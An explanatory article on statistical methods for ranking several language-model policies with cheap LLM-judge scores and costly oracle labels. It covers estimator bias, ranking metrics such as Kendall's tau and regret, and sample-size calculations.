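# Ranking many language-model policies on a fixed judging budget: how estimators and sample size affect the chance of finding the best

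## Policies, judges and trusted labels

Teams that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often have several versions to choose from. These versions may differ in their model, their system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's input) or their settings. A *policy* is one combination of model, prompt and settings. Teams usually compare policies by sending them all the same prompts and rating the responses. People trust ratings from human experts most, but experts are slow and expensive, so many teams now leave most of the rating to another language model, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge is cheap but makes mistakes. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how many cheap scores and how many trusted ratings to buy, and how to combine them so that the policy it ranks first is the best one.

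### The running case

Suppose a team runs five policies on the same 5,000 prompts, producing 25,000 responses. A judge score costs about $0.00014, so scoring every response costs $3.50. A trusted rating, or *oracle label*, costs about $0.0022, roughly sixteen times as much, so labelling every response would cost $55. These prices are derived from the costs that Landesberg and Narayan report in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the fullest single experiment on the subject. They also maintain the software they recommend in the paper.

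Their prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They kept 4,961 of 5,000 prompts after dropping those with missing data, and used the round number for the cost arithmetic. The five policies were:

- *base*: Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, with a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant;
- *clone*: the same model and instruction with a different random seed;
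- *premium*: the larger Llama 3.1 405B with the same instruction;
- *parallel universe*: the base model with an instruction to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improves the user's life;
- *unhelpful*: the base model with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user.

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the oracle was GPT-5, a much stronger one. Both had the same instructions to give a score from 0 to 100 based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

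"Correct" in this experiment therefore means "what GPT-5 answered", which is good enough for studying a method. In real use, Landesberg and Narayan note, the oracle would typically be human raters or a measured business result. They assume, without testing, that the oracle tracks what the people concerned actually value. Statistical methods cannot fix a badly chosen oracle.

A saving of fifty dollars doesn't justify an elaborate method, but the case is useful because it shows the relative cost of the oracle and the judge. If the oracle were a panel of experts at, say, $2 a label, the same 25,000 labels would cost $50,000, while the judge would still cost $3.50.

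### From prompt to ranking

The team draws prompts, each of the five policies responds to every prompt, and the judge scores every response. The team also obtains oracle labels for a small random share of the scored responses. An *estimator* is a rule that turns the scores and labels into one estimate per policy, and sorting the five estimates gives the ranking. Because all the policies answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower all their results together, and this shared effect cancels out when the team compares one policy with another.

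Landesberg and Narayan budget $0.55 for 250 oracle labels, which cover 5% of one policy's responses. They use those labels to learn how judge scores relate to oracle labels, then apply that relationship to all five policies. Labelling 5% of every policy's responses instead would raise the total from $4.05 to $6.25. Reusing the labels therefore saves a further $2.20, at the risk that the relationship does not hold for the other four policies. The budget excludes the cost of generating the responses.

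### Value, gap and error

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a smaller, public sample from the same project, in which 480 responses from the base policy have both a judge score and an oracle label. A reader can check the numbers from this sample by hand.

The *policy value* is the average oracle label that a policy's responses would receive over the whole population of prompts. In symbols, V = E[Y], where Y is the oracle label of the policy's response to a randomly drawn prompt. Nobody observes V directly, but the 480 labels give an estimate of about 0.754 for the base policy.

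A *gap* is the difference between two policies' values. By Sood's figures, the base policy's value was 0.645 higher than the unhelpful policy's on 20 prompts that both answered. The gap between the base policy and the clone was 0.004 on 14 shared prompts.

One *estimator* averages the 480 oracle labels and gives 0.754. Another averages the 480 judge scores for the same responses and gives 0.840.

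*Bias* is the difference between an estimator's average over many repetitions of the evaluation and the true value. The raw judge average has a bias of about 0.840 − 0.754 = 0.086. Given the spread of the two sets of ratings and their correlation, this difference is about nine times what random variation in 480 responses would typically produce, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

*Variance* measures how much an estimate would vary if the team repeated the evaluation with fresh prompts. For a simple average, it equals the variance of the individual ratings divided by the number of ratings. The 480 oracle labels have a standard deviation of 0.227, so the variance of their average is 0.227² / 480, or about 0.00011. The *standard error* is the square root of this variance, about 0.010, and is on the same scale as the ratings.

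A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 0.734 to 0.774. If the estimator has no bias, about 95 of every 100 intervals built this way from repeated samples would contain the true value. The same calculation for both averages shows why bias matters. The last column assumes that the means and standard deviations would stay the same with 5,000 responses.

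| Average of | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error, 480 responses | 95% interval, 480 responses | 95% interval, 5,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels | 0.754 | 0.227 | 0.010 | 0.734 to 0.774 | 0.748 to 0.760 |
| Judge scores | 0.840 | 0.132 | 0.006 | 0.828 to 0.852 | 0.836 to 0.844 |

The judge scores vary less than the labels, so they give a narrower interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. Using ten times as many responses narrows the interval further without correcting that error.

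Even a team that labels every response, as in the oracle row, keeps some uncertainty because its prompts are only a sample of those that users will send. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* about evaluations that rely on humans alone, where the average depends on which prompts were sampled even if every label is right.

### Picking the best, ordering them all, stating each value

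How much data the team needs depends on what it wants to know, and people often run three different goals together.

Picking the best policy is usually the least demanding task. Five policies form ten pairs, but only the four that include the best policy matter. A team can also drop weak candidates early. In Sood's sample, the base policy beat the unhelpful one on all 20 shared prompts, so a team could discard the unhelpful policy and spend the rest of its judging budget on the others. If the two leading policies are nearly equal, telling them apart takes a great many prompts, but choosing the wrong one sacrifices little quality.

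Ranking all five policies is harder because every neighbouring pair has to be in the right order, including pairs at the bottom whose order matters little. The smallest gap between neighbours therefore determines how many prompts are needed. In the running case, one gap is zero by design because the clone is the base policy with another random seed. These two have no true order, so adding prompts can't reveal one.

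Estimating each policy's value is a different task from ranking the policies. A team that wants every value to within 0.02 needs roughly 500 oracle labels per policy if it simply averages them (1.96 × 0.227 / √500 is just under 0.02), however far apart the policies are. It also needs an unbiased estimator. Landesberg and Narayan separate ranking from what they call levels because a ranking doesn't change if the errors preserve the order, whereas a level is right only if the average error for that policy is zero. If the judge overrated all five policies by the same 0.086, the team would still rank them correctly, but all five published values would be wrong.

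### The judge as a surrogate

Landesberg and Narayan treat the judge score as a *surrogate*, a medical term for a quick, cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. For example, a trial may record blood pressure because counting strokes would take years. The judge score and the oracle label are two measurements of the same response, and neither causes the other, so changing a policy to raise its scores does not guarantee that its labels will improve.

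The medical literature also describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate correlates with the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The same could happen with language models. Judges often reward long answers, so a new system prompt that makes every answer longer could raise the average score while users find the product more tiresome, even if higher scores went with happier users among the old answers. A good correlation on one policy's responses does not rule this out, and the correlation may not be very good, as in Sood's 480 responses, where it was 0.39.

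### Two ways a ranking goes wrong

The first is chance, when the team happens to draw prompts that suit the weaker policy and it comes out ahead. Using more prompts reduces this risk, but slowly. The standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

The second is judge error that differs between policies, and more prompts do nothing for it. Lee and colleagues give a formula that makes the reason plain. They consider a judge that marks each response as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the true share of correct responses, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct response, and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of responses that the judge accepts is then, on average,

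(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

The expression does not depend on the number of prompts. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, values that Lee and colleagues use in their simulations, it becomes 0.6 × θ + 0.3. If two policies have true shares of 0.60 and 0.55, the judge's averages will settle at 0.66 and 0.63. Both averages are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.03, which makes it harder to detect through the noise, but the order is right.

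Now suppose that the second policy writes its wrong answers in a more confident style, and the judge rejects only half of them. For that policy q₀ falls to 0.5, and its average approaches 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.5 = 0.72. The worse policy now leads by 0.06, and adding prompts will only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

The two causes can look alike in a single evaluation. On 15 prompts in Sood's sample, the parallel universe policy scored 0.087 higher than base under the oracle labels but 0.007 lower under the judge. Fifteen prompts are too few to show whether the judge consistently misjudges that policy or the sample was unlucky.

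Repeating a ranking on many splits of the data helps to separate judge error from bad luck. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, treating human votes as the truth, and repeated this on 100 random splits. Raw verdicts from GPT-4.1 reproduced the human order in 86 splits, while raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never did. The rank correlation they report for Gemini implies that exactly one of the fifteen pairs was reversed in practically every split. Such a consistent mistake looks like judge error rather than bad luck. However, each split tested on 90% of the same votes, so the 100 results were far from independent, and an oddity in that one collection of votes could also have produced a consistent reversal.

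The five policies in the running case answer identical prompts, so differences in prompts cannot be the cause. But the policies differ in response style, and the relation between judge score and oracle label can change with style. Landesberg and Narayan call it a failure of *transport* when what the team learned about the judge on one policy does not hold on another. They learned the relation on the base policy and found no significant average error on the clone, premium and parallel universe policies, but their estimate for the unhelpful policy was still 0.31 too high.

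The unhelpful policy still ranked last because its gap to the others was larger than the error. The paper seems to mislabel 0.48 as this policy's value after correction. If that label were right, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, above the other policies' values of about 0.75, and the ranking would have been wrong. The figures are consistent if 0.48 was the estimate before correction and the true value is near 0.17. The unhelpful policy scored 0.645 below base on Sood's 20 prompts, which also supports this reading.

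A much smaller error can do more damage when the gap between policies is small. In a second experiment, on short programming problems with automatic tests as the oracle, Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o mini judge several policies, including GPT-4o mini itself. That policy solved 80.9% of the problems, and the larger GPT-4o solved 87.4%. They learned the relation between judge scores and oracle labels from GPT-4o's answers, and the resulting estimate for GPT-4o mini was 6.5 percentage points too high, as large as the true gap. On those figures, the two policies would appear equal no matter how many problems the team added. Oracle labels on GPT-4o mini's own answers exposed the error.

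## Measuring whether a ranking is right

The oracle labels that revealed the error on GPT-4o mini can also be used to check whole rankings. If a team has labelled every policy's responses on a large set of prompts, it can sort the policies by average label, treat that order as correct, and measure how closely a cheaper evaluation reproduces it. Which of two rankings counts as better can depend on which of the common measures of closeness the team uses.

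### Four measures

With P policies there are P(P − 1)/2 pairs, so five policies form ten. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the estimates put in the right order. Landesberg and Narayan count a pair as right when the estimated gap and the true gap have the same sign. If C pairs are right and D are wrong,

pairwise accuracy = C / [P(P − 1)/2].

*Kendall's τ* (tau) is a standard rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one:

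τ = (C − D) / [P(P − 1)/2].

Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so D equals the number of pairs minus C. Substituting this gives

τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1.

A pairwise accuracy of 90% is therefore equivalent to a τ of 0.8. Readers can use the same conversion to check published figures. For example, Landesberg and Narayan's best estimator has an average pairwise accuracy of 94.4%, which matches its τ of 0.888.

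*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of repeated evaluations in which the policy ranked first is truly the best. *Regret* is the value lost by choosing the policy ranked first:

regret = value of the best policy − value of the chosen policy.

It is zero when the choice is right and small when the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best.

Suppose that policies A to E have true values of 0.80, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.20.

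| Estimated order | Wrong pairs | Pairwise accuracy | τ | Best policy first? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | yes | 0 |
| B A C D E | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | no | 0.02 |
| A B C E D | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | yes | 0 |
| E A B C D | 4 | 60% | 0.2 | no | 0.60 |
| A E D C B | 6 | 40% | −0.2 | yes | 0 |

Swapping the top two policies and swapping the bottom two both leave nine of ten pairs in the right order, but only the top swap changes which policy the team deploys. The bottom swap doesn't matter to a team that only wants the best policy, even though the values of the two swapped policies differ by 0.50. In the last row, the team picks the best policy from a ranking that orders fewer pairs correctly than expected by chance.

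With P policies, only P − 1 of the pairs involve the best one, a share of 2/P. That share is 40% with five policies and 10% with twenty, so as the list grows, pairwise accuracy becomes a weaker measure of whether the ranking puts the best policy first.

Ties make the conversion between pairwise accuracy and τ inaccurate. Suppose that of ten pairs, eight are ranked correctly, one is ranked wrongly and one has equal estimates. Landesberg and Narayan's rule counts the tie as an error and gives 80%, which would convert to a τ of 0.6, but the formula for τ gives (8 − 1)/10 = 0.7. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses τ-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for ties and would give 0.74. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes a pairwise accuracy that also gives credit for correctly predicting a tie. Estimates often tie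 when they are averages of right-or-wrong marks on 50 prompts, but rarely when they are averages over thousands of prompts.

### Chance levels and easy pairs

A random order of five policies ranks 50% of pairs correctly on average, which gives an average τ of zero. It puts the best policy first 20% of the time and gets the whole order right one time in 120. In the example above, choosing a policy at random gives an average regret of 0.156, most of which comes from picking E.

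The scores of single random orders vary a lot around that 50%. Of the 120 possible orders of five policies, 14 have at most two wrong pairs, so guessing scores 80% or better about 12% of the time. One good score on five policies is therefore weak evidence that a method works. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats earlier advice to use at least ten models when estimating agreement between benchmarks. It gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero. This matches the usual formula for P models, 1/√(P − 1), which gives 0.5 for five.

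An obviously bad policy raises the pairwise score further. Four of the ten pairs include it, and any sensible method gets those four right. Guessing the other six gets three right on average, for a total score of 70%. Guessing among the other four policies finds the best one only 25% of the time. A pairwise score of 70% is a fairer baseline than 50% for a set like the running case, which includes an unhelpful policy. Dropping the bad policy and recomputing removes the inflation. A ranking with nine of the ten pairs right, including the four easy ones, has five of the remaining six right, so its score falls from 90% to 83%. Landesberg and Narayan keep the unhelpful policy in their ranking measures to test whether each estimator puts it last, so their pairwise scores are inflated in this way.

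Researchers who evaluate machine translation and summarization ran into this problem years ago. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a set of translation systems for which every automatic metric correlated above 0.97 with human scores, as long as the set included the most extreme outlier. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed summarization papers and found that the average reported improvement was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a score based on shared words. When two systems differed by less than 0.5 points, which one scored higher on ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with which one human judges preferred.

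The remedy is to report accuracy separately for large and small gaps. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) did this for small subsets of well-known benchmarks, using published results for hundreds of models. For models two percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, no method of choosing ten questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time.

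They also found that methods can have very different values of τ on two benchmarks but tell models apart about equally well on both. One method of choosing ten questions had a τ of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and only 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On both, it put models at least six points apart in the right order at least 80% of the time. The same 470 models scored from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21 to 45 on GPQA, so BIG-Bench Hard probably produced many more easy pairs. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) shows that the agreement between Chatbot Arena and other benchmarks also depends on whether one compares the top five, ten or fifteen models. A τ measured on someone else's candidates is therefore a poor guide to the τ one would get on one's own, especially if one's own are all good.

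### The reference ranking is also an estimate

All these measures treat the reference order as the truth, but it comes from a finite number of labels that contain errors. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that even a metric that predicted every system's true human score would not correlate perfectly with the observed human scores, because those are noisy. In the running case, GPT-5 labeled each response once, at a setting that makes its answers partly random, and Landesberg and Narayan did not rescore any responses to measure how much the labels vary.

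Near-identical policies make this worse. With the standard deviation of 0.227 in Sood's sample, the difference between two averages of 5,000 labels has a standard error of up to 0.0045. The base policy and its clone will therefore almost always differ by a few thousandths, and the reference ranking will put one above the other by chance. If the estimates were independent of that chance ordering, even a perfect method would get this pair right only half the time and average 95% over the ten pairs.

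Landesberg and Narayan nevertheless report 99% at their largest sample size. This is probably because the estimates and the reference use the same responses, so the judge scores can reproduce an accidental difference between base and clone. Those runs also use nearly all the prompts, so the judge scores stay the same from run to run and only the choice of labelled responses changes. An order that matched the reference once would then match it nearly every time. The 99% figure shows that the method reproduces the order in this collection of responses, which is easier than finding the order over all the prompts that users might send.

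A team can measure how much agreement the labels allow. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, present a tool that retrieves benchmark questions relevant to a given use. They wanted to know whether the retrieved questions rank eight models in the same order as an established test for that use, and they needed to separate real disagreement from the effect of a small sample. Their procedure was as follows:

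1. Rank the models on the full established test.
2. Draw a random subset of that test, as large as the retrieved set, and rank the models again.
3. Compute τ between the two rankings, repeat 50 times and average.

The average is a ceiling for a set of that size. If the τ from the retrieved questions is well below it, small samples cannot explain the gap. For some uses, the retrieved questions gave a τ near zero or negative, while the ceiling was much higher.

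The same steps work with policies and oracle labels. If rankings from 250 labelled prompts agree with the full reference on 92% of pairs, and rankings from judge scores on 250 prompts agree on 90%, the judge accounts for little of the disagreement. The procedure's weakness is that each subset is part of the full set, so agreement approaches 100% as the subset grows, however noisy the full ranking is. Diddee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of separately drawn subsets, and on most tasks the results were close to the ceiling.

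Deutsch and colleagues ran a similar check on human ratings. They had 100 rated summaries per system, with 16 systems in one dataset and 25 in another. When they resampled the summaries twice and ranked the systems each time, the two human rankings reached a τ of only 0.8 to 0.85, so they disagreed on 8 to 10% of pairs. A perfect method would agree somewhat more with a single human ranking, because only one of the two rankings being compared would be noisy. For example, if each set of ratings has a 95% chance of ordering a pair correctly, two independent sets agree on that pair 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, while the true order agrees with either set 95% of the time.

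A random baseline can also show when a change in ranking might be due only to using fewer questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports on removing questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, if they contained superficial clues that models could exploit. Across 14 models, the rank correlation between the cleaned and full versions was 0.915. For 50 random subsets of the same size as the cleaned version, the average correlation with the full version was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets fell below 0.915.

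*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur et al., 2024) proposes another approach, *soft pairwise accuracy*, which does not require a winner in every pair of systems. For each pair, the method runs 1,000 shuffles, each of which randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual test sentences. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference between the systems is at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and about 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. The pair's credit is 1 minus the absolute difference between the p-value from human ratings and the p-value from the automatic metric.

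If the oracle p-value for base and clone were 0.50, a judge p-value of 0.60 would receive a credit of 0.90, while a judge that confidently preferred one of them, with a p-value of 0.01, would receive 0.51. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give 0 or 1 in either case, depending on luck. On six translation datasets, the softer measure produced 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics, and the organizers of the field's main annual comparison adopted it in 2024.

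### How often the winner changes

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how far a good rank correlation ensures a reliable choice of winner. They wrote 20 instruction prompts for each of two tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and tried them on three small open models. Each combination of an instruction and a model is a policy here. They scored the policies on random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions, five times for each size, using the same questions for all 20 instructions.

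The answers were checkable and the models ran without random sampling, so the rankings changed only because the questions did, not because of judge error or random variation in the responses. The table gives the GSM8K results for the smallest and largest subsets. Spearman's ρ (rho) is the correlation between the positions in two rankings, and both correlations are averages over the ten pairs of runs. Top-1 consistency is the share of the five runs won by the most frequent winner.

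| Model | Questions | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Top-1 consistency | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 60% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 40% | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 50 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 40% | 4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 200 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 40% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 40% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 200 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 60% | 3 |

Du and colleagues summarize top-1 consistency with 50 questions as around 40%, although it was 60% for Mistral. Phi shows most clearly that runs can agree on most of a ranking but disagree on the winner. With 200 questions, its rankings had a ρ of 0.91 and a τ of 0.77, so two runs agreed on about 88% of pairs, yet five runs produced three different winners. On MMLU with 200 questions, Mistral had a different winner in every run. Du and colleagues explain that the runs consistently identify the poor instructions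 but reshuffle the good ones, which is consistent with easy pairs raising the overall agreement.

The consistency figures are rough, however. With five runs, the measure can only be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If each run had picked its winner at random from the 20 instructions, the expected consistency would be about 29%, and it would reach 40% or more in roughly two cases out of five. So 40% is hardly distinguishable from a random choice of winner. Mistral's fall from 60% to 40% as the subsets grew is a difference of one run. The measure also doesn't compare winners with a reference ranking, so an instruction that won all five runs would score 100% whether or not it was the best.

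The authors also don't report regret. If the competing winners were nearly equal, as they suggest, the changes may have reduced accuracy only slightly. They tested a more cautious rule, which subtracts a penalty for variability from each instruction's average score before choosing. They chose an instruction using four runs and measured its accuracy on the fifth. The results only weakly support the rule. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and subset size, it did better in six, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest gain was from 22.8% to 31.2%, for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, but results in that setting varied by about 13 points from run to run.

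### Matching the measure to the decision

A team that will deploy one policy should look at regret first, because it weights each mistake by how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one. Top-1 accuracy matters more if the team wants to announce which policy is best, but it is misleading when the top two policies are practically equal, since choosing either would be fine. A team that will send a shortlist to human experts should look at how often the best policy appears among the top two or three.

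Pairwise accuracy and τ suit a published league table, where readers may compare any two entries, and they are most informative when broken down by the size of the gap between policies. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) also uses exact-match accuracy, the share of trials that recover the entire order. This is strict for a long list, because a single swapped pair counts as failure. None of these measures shows whether the estimated values are accurate.

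The team can't estimate any of these measures from one run. A single run either finds the best policy or doesn't, and with five policies its pairwise accuracy has only eleven possible values. If the true top-1 accuracy is 80%, the standard error of an estimate from R independent runs is √(0.8 × 0.2 / R), which is 18 percentage points for five runs and just under 6 for fifty. Landesberg and Narayan used 50 runs for each combination of settings, and Yauney and colleagues found that their results had settled by 50 runs.

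For such runs, a team needs a pilot set in which every response has both a judge score and an oracle label. It draws a random subset of prompts, the same ones for every policy, and hides all the oracle labels except the share it plans to buy. It then ranks the policies, compares the result with the full reference, and repeats the process with a new subset. The subsets should be much smaller than the pilot set, or the runs will share most of their prompts and look more consistent than fresh evaluations would. Setting aside half the prompts for the reference, as Yauney and colleagues did in one of their tests, also prevents the estimates from matching random errors in the reference.

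Without a fully labelled pilot set, a team can resample its prompts and see how much the ranking changes. *Benchmark^2* (2026) defines a stability score as the average τ between rankings from 100 resamples, and calls a score above 0.7 high. But stability is not evidence that the judge is right. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the ranking from Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts was very stable but never matched the human order.

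## How prompts, gaps and the number of policies set the error rate

A pilot set shows how often rankings go wrong on one collection of prompts. If the estimator has no bias, a team can also predict the error rate before buying any ratings, using the gap between the policies, how much that gap varies from prompt to prompt, and the number of prompts. These calculations leave out judge bias, which more prompts do not reduce.

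### Two policies

Suppose policy A is better than policy B by a gap Δ, and both answer the same n randomly drawn prompts. For each prompt, the team subtracts B's rating from A's. Over the whole population of prompts these differences average Δ, and their standard deviation is σ_d. The average of n differences therefore has a standard error of σ_d/√n, and with a hundred or more prompts it follows a normal distribution closely. The team ranks B first when this average falls below zero, which is Δ√n/σ_d standard errors below its expected value. So

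chance of misordering = Φ(−Δ√n/σ_d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With σ_d = 0.2, the formula gives these chances:

| Prompts | Gap 0.005 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 400 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 784 | 24% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1,600 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% |

A gap half as large needs four times as many prompts for the same error rate.

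### Why all policies should answer the same prompts

The standard deviation of the differences depends on how closely the two policies' ratings move together:

σ_d² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of each policy's ratings, and ρ is the correlation between the two policies' ratings across prompts. ρ is positive if both policies tend to do badly on the same prompts, and zero if they answer different prompts.

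Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 and ρ is 0.5. Then σ_d is 0.2 with shared prompts and 0.28 with separate prompts, so a team using separate prompts needs twice as many per policy for the same error rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in variance from sharing prompts "free", since the number of ratings stays the same.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared questions. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' marks was about the same as the variance of one model's marks, which is half what it would be if the models answered separate questions. For right-or-wrong marks, one model's variance is p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. At 50% accuracy, σ_d is therefore about 0.5, and a team needs roughly six times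 as many prompts as in the table.

Individual pairs of policies can be much easier or harder to tell apart than this. With right-or-wrong marks, only the prompts that one policy gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, uses the share of such prompts as the variance of the difference. If two policies disagree on 5% of prompts, σ_d is about 0.22. If they disagree on 40%, it is about 0.63, and the team needs eight times as many prompts to detect the same gap. A small edit to a system prompt may change few outcomes, so a team can sometimes detect a small improvement with a modest sample.

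Part of σ_d comes from randomness in the responses, because a policy can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Wang found that when models answer the same questions, this randomness typically contributes more than the choice of questions does. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces it. In a 198-question example from Miller, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

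But ten answers need ten times as many judge scores. Let M be the number of scores per policy, r the number of responses per prompt, ω² the variance of the difference due to prompts and s² the variance due to responses. The variance of the estimated gap is then

(rω² + s²)/M,

which is smallest when r is 1. In Miller's example, the same 1,980 scores per policy spent on 1,980 different questions would lower the detectable gap to about 4.2 points. Repeated responses make sense mainly when the team has run out of prompts.

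The prompts also have to be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model on this test was 3.05 times the one that treats the questions as unrelated, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, although the tests were set to limit this to 5%. Grouping the tasks by repository lowered the rate to 3.5%.

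### How many prompts to detect a gap

*Power* is the chance that a test finds a real difference statistically significant. A two-sided test at the 5% level does so when the estimated gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be larger still, at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ_d/√n and solving for n gives

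n = (2.80 × σ_d/Δ)².

With Δ = 0.02 and σ_d = 0.2, a team needs about 784 prompts to find a statistically significant difference in 80% of evaluations. With that many prompts, the chance of misordering the two policies is Φ(−2.80), or about 0.3%. In the remaining 19.7% of evaluations, the team ranks the policies correctly, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The number of prompts needed therefore depends on what the team plans to do. If it has to deploy one of the two policies and both cost the same, it can choose the one with the higher average, which will be the better policy 95% of the time with about 270 prompts. If it wants to publish a claim that A beats B, or if switching is expensive, it should plan for enough prompts to detect a statistically significant difference.

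The same formula, solved for Δ, gives the *minimum detectable difference*, 2.80 × σ_d/√n. With σ_d = 0.2 and the 5,000 prompts of the running case, it is 0.008. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models, averages it over all pairs of nine models and reports values from 0.008 to 0.087 across benchmarks. These averages are only a rough guide, since a particular pair may disagree more often than most. A significance test can still detect a gap below the minimum, but it will miss it more than 20% of the time.

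Small tests can reliably detect only large differences between models. According to Wang's figures for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the observed difference between two models near 50% accuracy must be 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that they were tested on the same problems, and 8 points if it uses the pairing. Even with pairing, a true gap of exactly 8 points would reach significance only half the time, and 80% power requires a true gap of about 11 points.

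Calibrating a judge on a limited number of oracle labels adds noise that more prompts do not remove. Landesberg and Narayan found that with 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, this noise accounted for about 90% of the variance of their recommended estimator, so they include it in their charts of detectable differences. They suggest that a team working in a new domain start with about 2,000 prompts, label a quarter of them, and use the results to plan later evaluations. For a calibrated judge, 784 prompts is probably too few.

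### Adding more policies

With K policies, the best one loses first place if at least one of its K − 1 rivals overtakes it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If Δ is the gap to the closest rival and σ_d is the same for every pair, then

chance of choosing the wrong policy ≤ (K − 1) × Φ(−Δ√n/σ_d).

This bound counts an evaluation twice if two rivals overtake the best policy, so it is too high when errors are common. An exact answer is available if every rival is worse by the same gap Δ, and if the policies' errors are independent once the effect of the shared prompts has cancelled out. Each policy's average then has its own error, with a standard deviation of σ_d/√(2n). Suppose the best policy's error is z of these standard deviations. Any one rival stays below it with probability Φ(z + √2 × Δ√n/σ_d), and all K − 1 do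 so with that probability raised to the power K − 1. Averaging over z gives

top-1 accuracy = ∫ Φ(z + √2 × Δ√n/σ_d)^(K−1) φ(z) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of z.

Suppose the team has 5,000 judge scores to split evenly among its policies, with Δ = 0.02 and σ_d = 0.2. Each policy gets 1,000 prompts if there are five policies and 100 if there are fifty. The first and last rows below show these two cases, and the middle rows change one thing at a time.

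| Policies | Prompts for each | Total scores | Bound on the error | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 3.8% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 63% | 63% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | above 100% | 23% |

Each added rival could outscore the best policy by luck. With 1,000 prompts per policy, the added rivals lower the chance of finding the best policy by only two percentage points, because each has just a 0.08% chance of beating it. With 100 prompts per policy, that chance rises to 16%, so adding rivals lowers the chance of finding the best policy much more. With 50 policies on the original budget, the team finds the best one less than a quarter of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

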